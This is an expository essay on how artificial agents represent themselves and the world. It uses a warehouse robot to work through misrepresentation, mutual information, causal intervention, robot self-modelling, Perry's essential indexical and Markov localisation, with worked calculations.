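# Self-representation and world-representation in artificial agents, and whether representations can causally guide action

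## What it means for an agent to represent something

A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how a person, an animal or a machine copes with things beyond its immediate reach, as when a rat heads for food at the far end of a maze. An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information and acts on it to pursue a goal. It can represent both its own condition and the world around it. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists all use the word "representation", but they require different things of it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared how the three fields use the word and allowed that perhaps no single concept would satisfy everyone, even among themselves.

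### A warehouse robot

Consider a robot that carries goods between the shelves of a warehouse and the loading dock. Its memory holds a battery register with the remaining charge as a percentage, a map of the shelves and corridors, an estimate of the robot's position on that map, and a one-bit flag labelled "corridor blocked". A camera at the mouth of the main corridor feeds a small program that sets the flag to 1 when something obstructs the corridor and to 0 when nothing does. The route planner, a separate program, reads the flag and sends the robot down the main corridor if it is 0 and the long way round if it is 1.

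Each of these items has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, which for the flag is a voltage in a memory cell. The content is what the vehicle represents as being the case, namely that something blocks the corridor. According to Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), a state has content if there is some way things must be for the state to be accurate. Egan illustrates the distinction between vehicle and content with an adding machine. One mapping links the machine's physical states to numerals, and another links the numerals to numbers. When the machine is in the states that stand for 2 and 3, ordinary physical causes push it into the state that stands for 5. Similarly, the bits 111110 stand for a charge of 62 percent in the robot's battery register, but elsewhere in memory they could stand for shelf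 62. The bits alone don't determine what they represent, and philosophers have rival theories of what does.

Suppose a thumbprint on the camera lens sets the flag to 1 while the corridor is empty. The memory cell works perfectly, but its content is false. This is misrepresentation, and most theorists think an account of representation has to allow for it. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, shows why with a deliberately crude theory that nobody has held, on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp may cause the same state in an observer. On the crude theory, that state means "red, or white under a red lamp", so it can never be mistaken. Similarly, the robot's flag would mean "obstruction or thumbprint", so it would be true even when only a thumbprint had set it.

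There is some disagreement about whether something must be capable of error to count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) does not include this condition, because error alone does not explain failure. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map of Toronto that is wrong about every street except the highways. This is a fair objection to using failure to test what a system represents. It does not show that a representation need not be capable of error, however, because the map in the example is wrong about most of the city.

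### Representing oneself, the world, and one's place in it

A self-representation concerns the agent's own states, body or tendencies. The battery register is one, and so would be a number that gives the robot's confidence in its latest camera reading. The map and the flag are world-representations because they concern things outside the robot.

The position estimate is harder to classify. It concerns the robot, but as one object among others in the building, so it belongs with world-representation. This part is called self-location, and it specifies which thing in the world the agent is, and where and when it is. A representation of the world can be accurate without it. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, point out that a rat with a map of its maze cannot plan a route unless it can also represent its own present location on the map,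 because it would not know where the route should start. In their human example, a patient cannot keep a dental appointment just by knowing that Liz Taylor is due at noon on the 1st of April. She must also know that she is Liz Taylor and that today is the 1st of April.

A version of the same problem arises in the warehouse. Suppose a central server sends twelve robots the same map, which marks each robot's exact position with a dot. A robot cannot use the map to navigate until it has identified which dot marks its own position.

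### Tracking and action guidance

When people say that a representation guides action, they conflate two causal claims. The first, tracking, is that the internal state depends on the fact it represents, so that the state changes when the fact does. The second, action guidance, is that what the agent does depends on the internal state. Both hold in a working robot. For example, a pallet in the corridor changes an internal flag, and that change alters the robot's route.

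Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose a software update makes the planner choose the shortest path without reading the flag. The flag still changes with the corridor as before, but the robot drives up to one pallet after another. Or suppose the camera cable works loose while the flag is at 1. The flag then stays at 1 whatever happens in the corridor, and the robot takes the long way round for weeks even though the main corridor is clear. Its route still depends on the flag, because a 0 would send it down the main corridor.

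An engineer who wants to know whether the robot represents the corridor therefore has to check two things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Carrying information

In the least demanding, statistical sense, a state is connected to a fact if it carries information about the fact, meaning that learning the state reduces uncertainty about the fact. Information theory measures this uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a more predictable variable has less.

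Let F be the fact (corridor blocked or clear) and R the state of the flag. The mutual information between them is the uncertainty about the fact minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read the flag:

I(F;R) = H(F) − H(F|R)

Suppose that pallets block the corridor half the time, and that the flag is right 90 percent of the time in both cases, blocked and clear. Before anyone reads the flag, the corridor is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(F) = 1 bit. The flag stands at 1 half the time: in 45 percent of all cases because there is a real obstruction, and in 5 percent by mistake. A reader who sees a 1 can therefore be 90 percent sure of an obstruction, and a reader who sees a 0 can be 90 percent sure that the way is clear. The remaining uncertainty is the same in both cases:

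H(F|R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

So I(F;R) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, which means the flag removes slightly more than half of the uncertainty. This arrangement is called a binary symmetric channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces it with a disk drive that flips ten percent of its bits, and Leslie's *Capacity of the Binary Symmetric Channel* (2012) also gives 0.47 as the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in ten.

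The figure depends on how often pallets block the corridor as well as on the flag's error rate. In a tidier warehouse, where pallets blocked the corridor only one percent of the time, a flag with the same error rate would carry about 0.025 bits, and only one raised flag in twelve would be correct.

### Why correlation is not yet representation

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a representation is true. A flag that is wrong 90 percent of the time, perhaps because an installer crossed two wires, carries the same 0.53 bits as one that is right 90 percent of the time, since a reader who knew about the wires could reverse it. The planner does not reverse it, so it sends the robot the wrong way nine times out of ten. Baker and colleagues make the point with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches to the left for things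 that are on the right. Their visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a measure of information cannot reveal the error.

The measure is also symmetric. Because I(F;R) equals I(R;F), the flag and the corridor carry the same amount of information about each other, yet nobody would say that the corridor represents the flag.

The more common complaint is that information is everywhere. When pallets block the main corridor, the robot takes a longer route with a ramp, and its motors run hotter. The temperature of the motor casing therefore carries information about the corridor, but no part of the robot uses it. Martínez has the same worry about tree rings, since an onlooker can learn a tree's age from them but nothing in the tree uses them. *Use and usability* adds the examples of heart rate, which varies with excitement, and green leaves, which indicate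 past sunlight. Some researchers call all such states representations. This is common in machine learning and does little harm there, since a researcher can study a state's mathematical properties without deciding whether it meets a stricter standard, but it is less helpful for explaining why the robot turned left.

Stricter accounts often add two further requirements, function and use. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) illustrates function by comparing a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, but the thermometer has the function of representing temperature, which it can perform badly. On use, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system may have high mutual information with some feature of its environment and still contain no state that represents it, because the system lacks a downstream process that is sensitive to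 what its states are about.

Yetman sets out conditions for a system to use a state as a representation. The state must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information in a way that enables robust behaviour towards the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink in stock at the printer's, but it represents only the streets because the driver does nothing that has to do with ink. The robot's flag likewise carries some information about the cleanliness of the lens, but it represents the corridor because that is what the robot steers around.

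A causal role is not enough without the other conditions. If someone used the map to soak up spilled milk, the outcome would depend on the map, but in a way that has nothing to do with Toronto. Similarly, if a wiring fault made the robot stall whenever the flag's memory cell held a 1, the robot's movements would depend on the flag, but the stall would not be a response to an obstruction in the corridor.

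### Intervention

Records of what the robot did are weak evidence for either causal link. Suppose the log shows that the robot took the longer route whenever the flag was 1. The planner may have read the flag, or a foreman may have seen the pallets and redirected the robot by radio. In the second case, the pallets caused both the flag's value and the choice of route, and neither affected the other.

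An intervention can separate these possibilities. Intervening means setting one variable from outside, leaving alone everything that isn't downstream of it, and seeing what changes. An engineer waits until the corridor is clear, then sets the flag to 1 and changes nothing else. If the robot goes the long way round, its route depends on the flag. If it drives straight on, the foreman was responsible. To test tracking, the engineer pushes a pallet into the corridor and watches the flag. Unlike mutual information, these interventions show the direction of the dependence, because the flag responds to the pallet but has no effect on it.

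Neuroscientists reason the same way. When a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many parts of its nervous system carry information about the motion. According to Baker and colleagues, a crucial part of the case that one visual area, MT, represents the motion is that interventions on it change the monkey's decisions.

Many current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that pass an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through successive layers of arithmetic. A network's activations are the numbers these layers compute on the way to an output. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* treats the pattern of activations across many inputs as the natural vehicle of content in such a system. Researchers can read every activation exactly and overwrite any of them, which no one can do with a brain. But changing one thing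 at a time is harder than with the robot's flag, which has a single bit and a single label. The same activations may carry information about whether a noun is singular and about the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. An edit aimed at the information about the noun may also disturb the rest, in which case a change in the output shows little about the noun.

The robot example leaves two questions open. The first is whether an agent needs a causal connection to represent something outside it, such as the corridor, but not to represent its own condition, such as the state of its battery. The second is whether a representation's content ever helps to cause action, or whether only its vehicle does. The robot's planner responds to a voltage. Egan holds that a representation takes part in causing things in virtue of its vehicle, and Yetman agrees that information as such plays no causal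 role. Yet the obvious way to explain the detour is to cite the content: the robot went the long way round because it represented the corridor as blocked.

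## Representing one's own internal states

Whether an agent needs a causal connection to represent something that is already part of it, such as the charge in a robot's battery, depends on the kind of self-representation. A battery reading, a model of a robot's legs and the sentence "I am a language model" are all about the agent that holds them, but they come about in very different ways.

### Four kinds of self-representation

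The simplest representation of an internal state is a monitored variable. In the warehouse robot, a circuit measures the battery's voltage, and a small program converts the measurement into a percentage and updates the battery register. Another program sends the robot to its charger when the percentage falls below 20. Nothing else in the robot has to use this number. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri call this self-monitoring in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored the April 2004 workshop, where researchers considered what self-awareness could mean in a machine. The report defines a self-monitoring system as one that observes, evaluates and adjusts its own processes for a purpose. Operating systems and insects do this without any general ability to reason.

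The workshop focused more on explicit self-awareness. A system has this if it holds a model of itself, such as its history, abilities and goals, in a form that its general reasoning can use and communicate. Suppose the warehouse robot could combine any facts in its memory. If its charge were 62 percent and each trip by the long route used 15 percent, it could work out that it had two trips left before it needed the charger. The program with the fixed threshold cannot do this, although it reads the same register. The same register can represent the charge in both cases, and the only difference can be which other processes have access to it.

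Amir and colleagues describe KRAKEN, an early system that asked people questions to fill a database with knowledge. Its first versions had no representation of their own goals or of why they were asking, so they could not judge whether a question was worth asking or might annoy the user. Cycorp, the company behind KRAKEN, began to fix this by storing a formal record of the whole exchange that the system could reason about. Current agents built around language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have the same gap. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes such an agent's model of its own capabilities, uncertainty and limits of knowledge as fragmentary.

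A body model represents the agent's physical shape and how it moves. For instance, it can predict where an arm will be from a set of joint angles. Psychologists distinguish a person's body image, which is their conscious picture of their body, from their body schema, which is an unconscious representation used for movement. Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020) apply this distinction to robotics in *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self*. Most robot body models resemble the schema because they help a controller choose motor commands.

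Finally, an agent can store a description of itself. A developer may train a language model to answer "What are you?" with "I am a language model", adjusting the network's parameters until that answer becomes likely. The model answers correctly because the developer knew what kind of system it was. If the training examples had come from a rival company's product, the model might have learned to give the rival's name just as fluently.

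### What a robot should know about its own mind

In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, John McCarthy (2004) lists what a machine could usefully know about its own mind, including its skills, intentions, hopes, regrets, activities in progress and conflicting wants. He prefers states that last and that the agent can observe. For example, an intention to retire to Florida may persist for decades, while the brain's state changes from moment to moment. He would also have liked a theorem-proving program to notice that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas.

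McCarthy writes such facts in logic. Holds(Hungry, s) means that the agent is hungry in situation s. Because Hungry is an object in this notation, the agent can compare it with Thirsty or Bored. Two of his formulas concern a battery. The first is:

Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

The first formula means that in situation s, the machine knows it will be aware whenever its battery is low. The second formula puts a "not" in front of ∀s′, so it means the machine knows it might fail to notice a low battery, perhaps because a sensor is broken. A robot that knows this could visit its charger on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a warning.

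These formulas cover only half of what tracking requires. Suppose "aware" means only that the machine has an internal record of a low battery. A register stuck at 5 percent would then satisfy the first formula, because it would show a low battery whenever the battery was low. But it would also show a low battery when the battery was full. To track the charge, the register must also stop showing a low battery once the battery is recharged.

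McCarthy sees no fundamental difference between self-awareness and other awareness. He compares being aware that one is hot with being aware that the room is hot, and doubts that observing oneself needs a special mechanism. He also points out that people have a fairly clear boundary, the skin, whereas a computer system's boundary may be somewhat arbitrary. If the warehouse robot's route planner runs on a central server, it is partly a matter of convention whether a server fault is a fact about the robot or about its surroundings.

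### Subject and route

What a representation is about is separate from how it is kept accurate. Amir and colleagues similarly distinguish the reference of a piece of information (what it pertains to) from its provenance (where it came from). Either can be the system itself or something else. The table applies the distinction to four cases.

| Representation | Subject | Route | How it can go wrong |
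|---|---|---|---|
| Battery register | Self | Inner channel | The sensor sticks |
| Body model relearned after damage | Self | Sensors | The body changes again |
| Trained-in sentence "I am a language model" | Self | Text | The text is false or out of date |
| Map of the warehouse | World | Sensors | Someone moves a shelf |

The body model is about the agent, as the battery register is, but its information reaches the agent by the same kind of route as the map's. The body model and the trained-in sentence are both examples of information about an agent that doesn't come from inside it. For an engineer who wants to know what could make a representation false, the route matters more than the subject. The engineer would check the map against the shelves and the body model against the legs.

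### Robots that model their own bodies

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that inferred its own shape. It had eight motorised joints, eight joint-angle sensors and two tilt sensors. Its program started with no information about how the parts fitted together and considered any flat arrangement of eight limbs, in chains or branching trees.

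The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program then produced 15 models, each a simulated body, and adjusted them to reproduce the recorded tilt. Next it searched for a movement on which the models' predictions differed most, since the result would best separate good models from bad ones. The robot made that movement, and the program revised the models using the new reading. After 16 such cycles, the program took the most accurate model, used it to develop in simulation a way of walking, and had the robot carry it out.

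The team ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions that used random movements throughout. All three versions used 16 physical movements and roughly 250,000 simulations per run. The full procedure found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 runs, against 7 and 8 for the random versions. The walking patterns the team derived from the best model moved the real robot forward, although not exactly as far as the model predicted.

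The team then removed the lower part of one leg. The program kept the arrangement it had found and adjusted only the sizes of the limbs. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the full procedure's estimate of its length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random versions. The program used the revised model to devise a new gait, and the robot walked again.

Although the legs were part of the robot, its program had to infer their length from tilt readings, and even the best version got the robot's overall shape wrong in more than half of the runs. The program could not measure the error of its candidate models, only how much they disagreed, and this disagreement correlated moderately with their true error (a rank correlation of 0.43).

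Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, has since replaced the tilt sensors with cameras. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson moved a robot arm with four joints through its range while one fixed camera photographed it. Their neural network takes the joint angles and a point in space, and predicts whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera can see it there. The system combines many such predictions into a silhouette, and training reduces the difference between that silhouette and the arm's real one. The researchers used 10,000 images to develop the model and another 2,000 to test it. When they replaced one link of the arm with a bent one, the predicted silhouettes no longer matched the photographs until they retrained the network on images of the bent arm.

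In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) mounted a camera on a robot with four legs and twelve motors and pointed it at the ground. A network predicts how a motor command will change the body's position and orientation, and the robot picks the best of up to 100 candidate commands. When the researchers fitted the robot with a hind leg whose end segment had been cut in half, it veered to the right. A second network estimated from the camera images how the robot had actually moved, and the mismatch with the prediction revealed the fault. The robot then moved randomly for about 30 minutes to collect 7,000 steps of data. After retraining on this data, it could walk forward again.

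The group's most recent robot is a face with soft silicone lips (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). According to Columbia Engineering, it learned to use its 26 facial motors by watching itself in a mirror.

A robot can walk again after an injury without representing the injury. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes self-modelling from methods that find a workable way of moving without first modelling the robot's configuration, and treats both as established ways to recover. The four-legged robot's predictions are better evidence of a self-representation than its walking, because they failed when its leg changed and became accurate again after retraining.

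*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that both camera studies assume the robot already knows which body in view is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. They trained a network to match a humanoid's joint readings with the body outlines that a fixed camera recorded at the same moment. The network picked the right body more than 99 percent of the time, even in simulated scenes where the other body was an identical robot. The researchers then used the chosen outlines to train a body model.

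To test how much the first step mattered, Chen and colleagues swapped some of the outlines, so that the training data sometimes showed the other body as the robot's own. A few swaps left a faint trace of the other body in the model. When half of the outlines were wrong, the overlap between the predicted and the true body fell from 0.90 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A self-representation that depends on a camera can therefore fail by representing another body as the agent's own.

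### States that display what they are about

Some self-representations need no tracking link, because they work like quotation. In the sentence "The word 'dock' has four letters", the quotation contains the word it refers to, so it cannot pick out a different word, as a description like "the third word on the sign by the exit" might after someone repaints the sign. A state that displays its own object, as a quotation does, is called self-presenting.

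A warehouse robot could use the same internal state to guide its actions and to report its goal. For example, one memory cell might contain "dock 3", and the planner would drive the robot to whatever dock the cell names. When an operator asks for the robot's current goal, a reporting program would read the same cell, and so read the goal itself. A status screen that copied the cell once a minute could show an out-of-date goal.

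The philosopher Jenann Ismael finds a related structure in human thought. In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) argues that the psychological part of a person's inner monologue describes the monologue itself, so the thoughts it reports need not take place anywhere else. Ismael compares the monologue to a spokesperson for the US Supreme Court. The justices have separate opinions, but the court has none until somebody announces a decision on its behalf, and making the announcement makes it true.

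Some philosophers have thought that a thought about itself makes no sense. Gilbert Ryle compared it to an arm that grasps itself (Ismael, *Self, Mind, Reflexivity*). The memory cell example shows that nothing has to grasp itself in this way, since two ordinary programs read the same cell.

The usual test for whether a representation tracks a fact is to change the fact and see whether the representation changes too. This test does not work for the robot's goal, because changing the goal is the same as changing the contents of the cell. The goal and the cell's contents are not two separate things that a causal link could connect.

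However, the cell is exempt from having to track the robot's goal only as long as it guides the robot's actions. If a software update made the planner take its goal from the central server instead, the cell could contain "dock 3" while the robot drove to dock 5. Ismael and the philosopher Daniel Dennett disagree about a similar point. Ismael reads Dennett as holding that the inner monologue is a convenient fiction and that many separate processes in the brain control behaviour without it. If so, a person does not settle anything by thinking "I have decided to leave". Ismael replies that the monologue can steer a person much as a central chart steers a ship, by bringing together information from many sources and feeding the resulting decisions back to the crew. The comparison shows that a self-representation can guide action, but not how often the human monologue does.

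A self-presenting state also guarantees very little. Suppose the robot assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a camera reading. A program that reads this number cannot be wrong about which number the robot assigned. But the number also represents the chance that the reading is correct, and to check that estimate, someone has to compare many readings given the same confidence with the actual corridor.

### Why most self-representations need tracking

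Most self-representations concern a state other than themselves, which may have changed since the last update or may be in another part of the machine. For example, if the battery register's sensor fails while the register reads 62, the robot continues making deliveries until the battery runs out, with the register still at 62. The battery and the register are only centimetres apart, but a broken wire inside the casing has the same effect as a loose cable on a camera outside it.

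The stuck register still represents the charge, since it could not be wrong if it represented nothing. The example shows that once tracking fails, a self-representation stays accurate only by luck, though it can keep its content. The same is true of the "corridor blocked" flag, so this is no reason to treat self-representation differently from world-representation.

Body models make the need for tracking even clearer, because they can seem accurate to the agent using them when they are not. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, built two models of the same simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. One model took its axes from images of the arm, and the other from measured positions of the arm's tip. The two models reproduced images of the arm almost equally well, differing by about 0.55 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity. But the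 image-based model's predictions of the tip's position were off by 34.2 mm on average, compared with 2.5 mm for the other model. Against a black background, the image-based model scored slightly better on image similarity.

The controller's own calculations did not reveal the models' errors either. With either model, it found joint angles that should have put the tip within about 0.03 mm of the target. When the arm carried out the movements, the average error was 7.6 mm with the image-based model and 2.3 mm with the other. Chen and Tan conclude that a self-model used for control needs an independent physical check. The numbers come from a simulated arm and may not carry over to other machines, but the same kind of gap can arise in any of them, because a calculation inside the model can only show whether a movement would succeed if the model were right.

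People can make the same kind of error, misrepresenting even their own hands. In the rubber hand illusion, which Hafner and colleagues discuss, an experimenter strokes a visible fake hand in time with the participant's own hidden hand. Many participants come to feel that the fake hand is theirs.

### What remains of the contrast

An agent can make some representations of itself true by adopting them. If the warehouse robot's planner acts on whatever goal is stored in the goal cell, writing "dock 3" into that cell gives the robot that goal. This works for goals and commitments, but not for facts about the robot's battery or legs, since setting the battery register to 100 does not charge the battery. It also doesn't work for representations of the world, since writing "clear" into the corridor flag does not move a pallet.

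Inner channels also make it easier to tell whose state is being represented. Beckermann (2003), in *Self-Consciousness in Cognitive Systems*, observes that a system could record its sensations as "a pain in the left knee" or "left arm itching" without any symbol for itself. If it never attributes pains to anyone else, every pain it records is its own. The warehouse robot's register likewise needs no label, because its only wire comes from the robot's own battery. If the central server sent the robot the charge of all twelve machines, each number would need a label, and a labeling mistake could send the wrong robot to the charger. Similarly, a robot navigating by a shared map must identify which dot marks its own position.

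A self-model may also stay accurate for longer between updates than a model of the world, at least until part of the robot breaks. Hu and colleagues model their legged robot separately from its tasks and surroundings because a robot's body usually changes less often than either. Similarly, a tennis player who takes up badminton has to learn new rules but not how to run. The separation is incomplete, because the robot's self-model predicts movement over the ground, and the same leg moves a robot differently on carpet and on slippery paper.

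## Representing where and what one is in the world

A warehouse robot cannot use even a perfect map until it has worked out where it is on the map. People likewise need to locate themselves in the world before they can act on what they know.

### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went around, and he eventually realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

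No other way of referring to Perry explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store" has the same problem. It would also not fit him if he had shaved and forgotten about it, whereas "I am making a mess" would still be true. Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls an indexical essential if replacing it with another term for the same thing ruins the explanation of what someone did.

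Time and place raise the same difficulty. A professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he realises that it starts now. The writer of a hiking guide, lost beside a lake, knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake but does not move until he believes that this is Gilmore Lake. Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who, where and when one is. Two lost campers could agree on every sentence in the guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

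Perry's case offers a reply to sceptics who say that there is nothing special about "I". In one version, he sees himself in a mirror, thinks "he is making a mess", and speeds up to catch the man. His mistake is partly like the common one of having two names for one thing without realising it, as when someone admires Cicero and despises Tully without knowing that they are the same man. The belief that Cicero is Tully would correct that person's mistake, and neither name in it has any special status. But to correct his own mistake, Perry needs a belief with "I" on one side.

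Perry concludes that what a person believes is different from the state the person is in when believing it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads each person to check their own cart, although each has a belief about a different person. Another shopper could believe what Perry came to believe, that this particular man was making a mess, and have no reason to check their own cart. This is also why all twelve robots in a warehouse can run the same software. The state "obstacle one metre ahead" makes each robot brake, although each has a different obstacle in front of it.

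In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022), Perry denies having claimed that the mind must contain an inner word for "I" or "now", as many readers thought he had. When a waiter puts a beer in front of him, he learns something about himself by seeing it, namely that he has a beer within reach, and he can pick it up without any inner "I". The robot can likewise brake for an obstacle without a symbol for itself, but it needs one when it receives information about itself in the same form as information about other robots, as on the shared map.

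### "You are here"

Maps in shopping malls often have a red dot labelled "you are here". The dot refers to a place partly by being at that place, as Rupert (2007) explains in *The Situated Self*, a review of Ismael's book of the same name. Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, uses the dot to illustrate how a mind locates itself. An agent's model of the world leaves the agent's own situation unspecified, and self-location supplies it. The agent has to keep locating itself as it moves and its surroundings change.

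On a mall map with a "You are here" dot, the word "here" can only refer to the spot where the board stands. The dot's position represents that spot as being, for example, next to the fountain, and this can be wrong. If workers hang the board at the wrong entrance, "here" still refers to the board's actual location, but the dot is in the wrong place on the map. If the mall printed the same map on leaflets, the dot would become wrong once a shopper carried a leaflet somewhere else.

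Rupert objects that a single fixed point does not help a navigator much. A shopper who can find herself on a map, but does not know its scale or which way she is facing, still cannot find the shoe shop. He also questions how an inner state could serve as the dot that marks one's location. On his reading of Ismael, a state represents a person's location if it has the right effect on their movements. For instance, someone who wants to leave a room moves from the represented location towards the door. But this only works if what the person wants is already settled, since someone who wanted to stay would not move. Rupert would rather use the state's causal connections to settle what it refers to. The difficulty is smaller for a warehouse robot, whose goal an engineer can read from a separate memory cell.

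### A token for oneself

Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, turn Perry's story into a design problem. A robot called JP-B4 is leaking oil and sees the oil on the floor. The problem is how JP-B4 could come to take itself, rather than another robot called KQ-C5, to the repair shop.

Whether a stored sentence leads JP-B4 to get itself repaired depends on how the symbol it uses for itself is connected to its motors. Suppose its repair program finds the robot named in the sentence and tows it to the shop. Given "I am leaking oil", the program would search for a robot called "I" and report that it could not find one. If the program also had a special rule that drives JP-B4 to the shop whenever the named robot is "JP-B4", the sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil" would work, even though it contains no indexical such as "I".

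Anderson and Perlis give three conditions for a token to be a self-representation. The agent must use the token to represent something, the token must represent the agent, and any action the agent aims at the token's object must in fact be directed at the agent. "The only bearded philosopher in the market" may meet the first two conditions for Perry, but it fails the third, because he would go down the next aisle to stop that person.

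The third condition is hard to meet only for an agent that can act on itself. A program that only answers questions would meet it automatically, because none of its actions could go to the wrong target.

Information also has to reach the right token. A robot's joint-angle sensors measure only its own body, so a designer can have the robot store all their readings under the token for itself. A camera shows many bodies, so the robot needs a way to pick out its own. If it measures every position relative to itself, one simple rule is to treat the object at the origin as itself, and therefore to treat an oil leak on that object as its own. If the camera can move, the robot also needs internal sensors to track where the camera is relative to its body.

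Channels that carry information about only one body also help to explain a feature of self-knowledge that philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. Someone who feels an itch cannot be right that somebody itches but wrong about who it is. By contrast, a person who glimpses a red sleeve in a crowded mirror can be right that somebody is wearing red but wrong to think it is her.

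The immunity covers whose itch it is, but not where it is. In the rubber hand illusion, people feel a touch in a fake arm, but Anderson and Perlis point out that they feel it as a touch on their own arm. People who have lost a limb may likewise feel sensations in the missing limb, which they feel as theirs. On Anderson and Perlis's account, the nervous system automatically assigns these signals to the person's own body, without first judging whose they are.

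A robot's joint readings are guaranteed to describe its own body only if they come from its own sensors. If an engineer connected KQ-C5's joint sensors to JP-B4 by radio, JP-B4 would record KQ-C5's bent elbow as its own.

An agent can be sure which body is its own and still not know much about where and what it is in the world. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, adapts an example from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda about a soldier who performs heroic deeds in battle and then loses his memory after an injury. The soldier could read every report about the hero without realising that it was about him, though he would still know that he himself was hungry.

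### How a robot computes its location

A robot usually cannot read its position on a map directly. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, it has to estimate its position from noisy and incomplete sensor data. Knowing that an obstacle is ahead is enough to avoid a collision, but not to reach a room on the other side of the building.

One standard method is Markov localisation. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) describes the method and the robots that used it to guide museum visitors in the late 1990s. The robot assigns a probability to every place where it might be. Roboticists call these probabilities the robot's belief, written Bel. The robot updates this belief with two rules.

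After a sensor reading s: Bel(l) ← α × P(s|l) × Bel(l)

After a movement a: Bel(l) ← the sum over all l′ of P(l|a,l′) × Bel(l′)

Here l is a possible location and l′ is a possible location before the movement. The first rule multiplies the probability of each location by the chance of getting that reading there. The constant α scales the results so that they add up to 1. The second rule updates the probabilities to account for the robot's movement.

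Suppose a robot is in a ring-shaped corridor of four cells, with doors at cells 1 and 2. Its door sensor is right 80 percent of the time, and each step moves it forward exactly one cell, with cell 4 leading back to cell 1. At first the robot could be in any cell. It gets a "door" reading, takes one step, and gets a "no door" reading.

| Stage | Cell 1 (door) | Cell 2 (door) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
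| Starting belief | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a "door" reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Belief after "door" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Belief after one step | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a "no door" reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Belief after "no door" | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

For the first reading, the robot multiplies 0.25 by 0.8 for the cells with doors and by 0.2 for the others. This gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5. Dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The step then moves each probability forward one cell, so cell 3 gets cell 2's 0.4. For the second reading, the multiplication gives 0.02, 0.08, 0.32 and 0.08. These also add up to 0.5, and dividing by it gives cell 3 a probability of 0.64. Cell 3 is the most probable because it is the only cell without a door that comes right after a cell with one.

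Real wheels slip, which makes the robot's belief about its position less certain. If the robot failed to move on one step in ten, and its calculation allowed for this, it would end up assigning cell 3 a probability of about 0.61.

The world affects this calculation through the door reading, which depends on whether there is a door beside the robot, and the record of movement, which depends on how far the wheels have turned. The robot does the rest internally, using a map and error rates it already has.

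If the sensor jams and always reads "door", the robot can still compute a confident answer. After a "door" reading, a step and another "door" reading, it assigns a probability of 0.64 to cell 2, wherever it really is. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the readings no longer depend on whether the robot is at a door, so they can't make its belief track its location.

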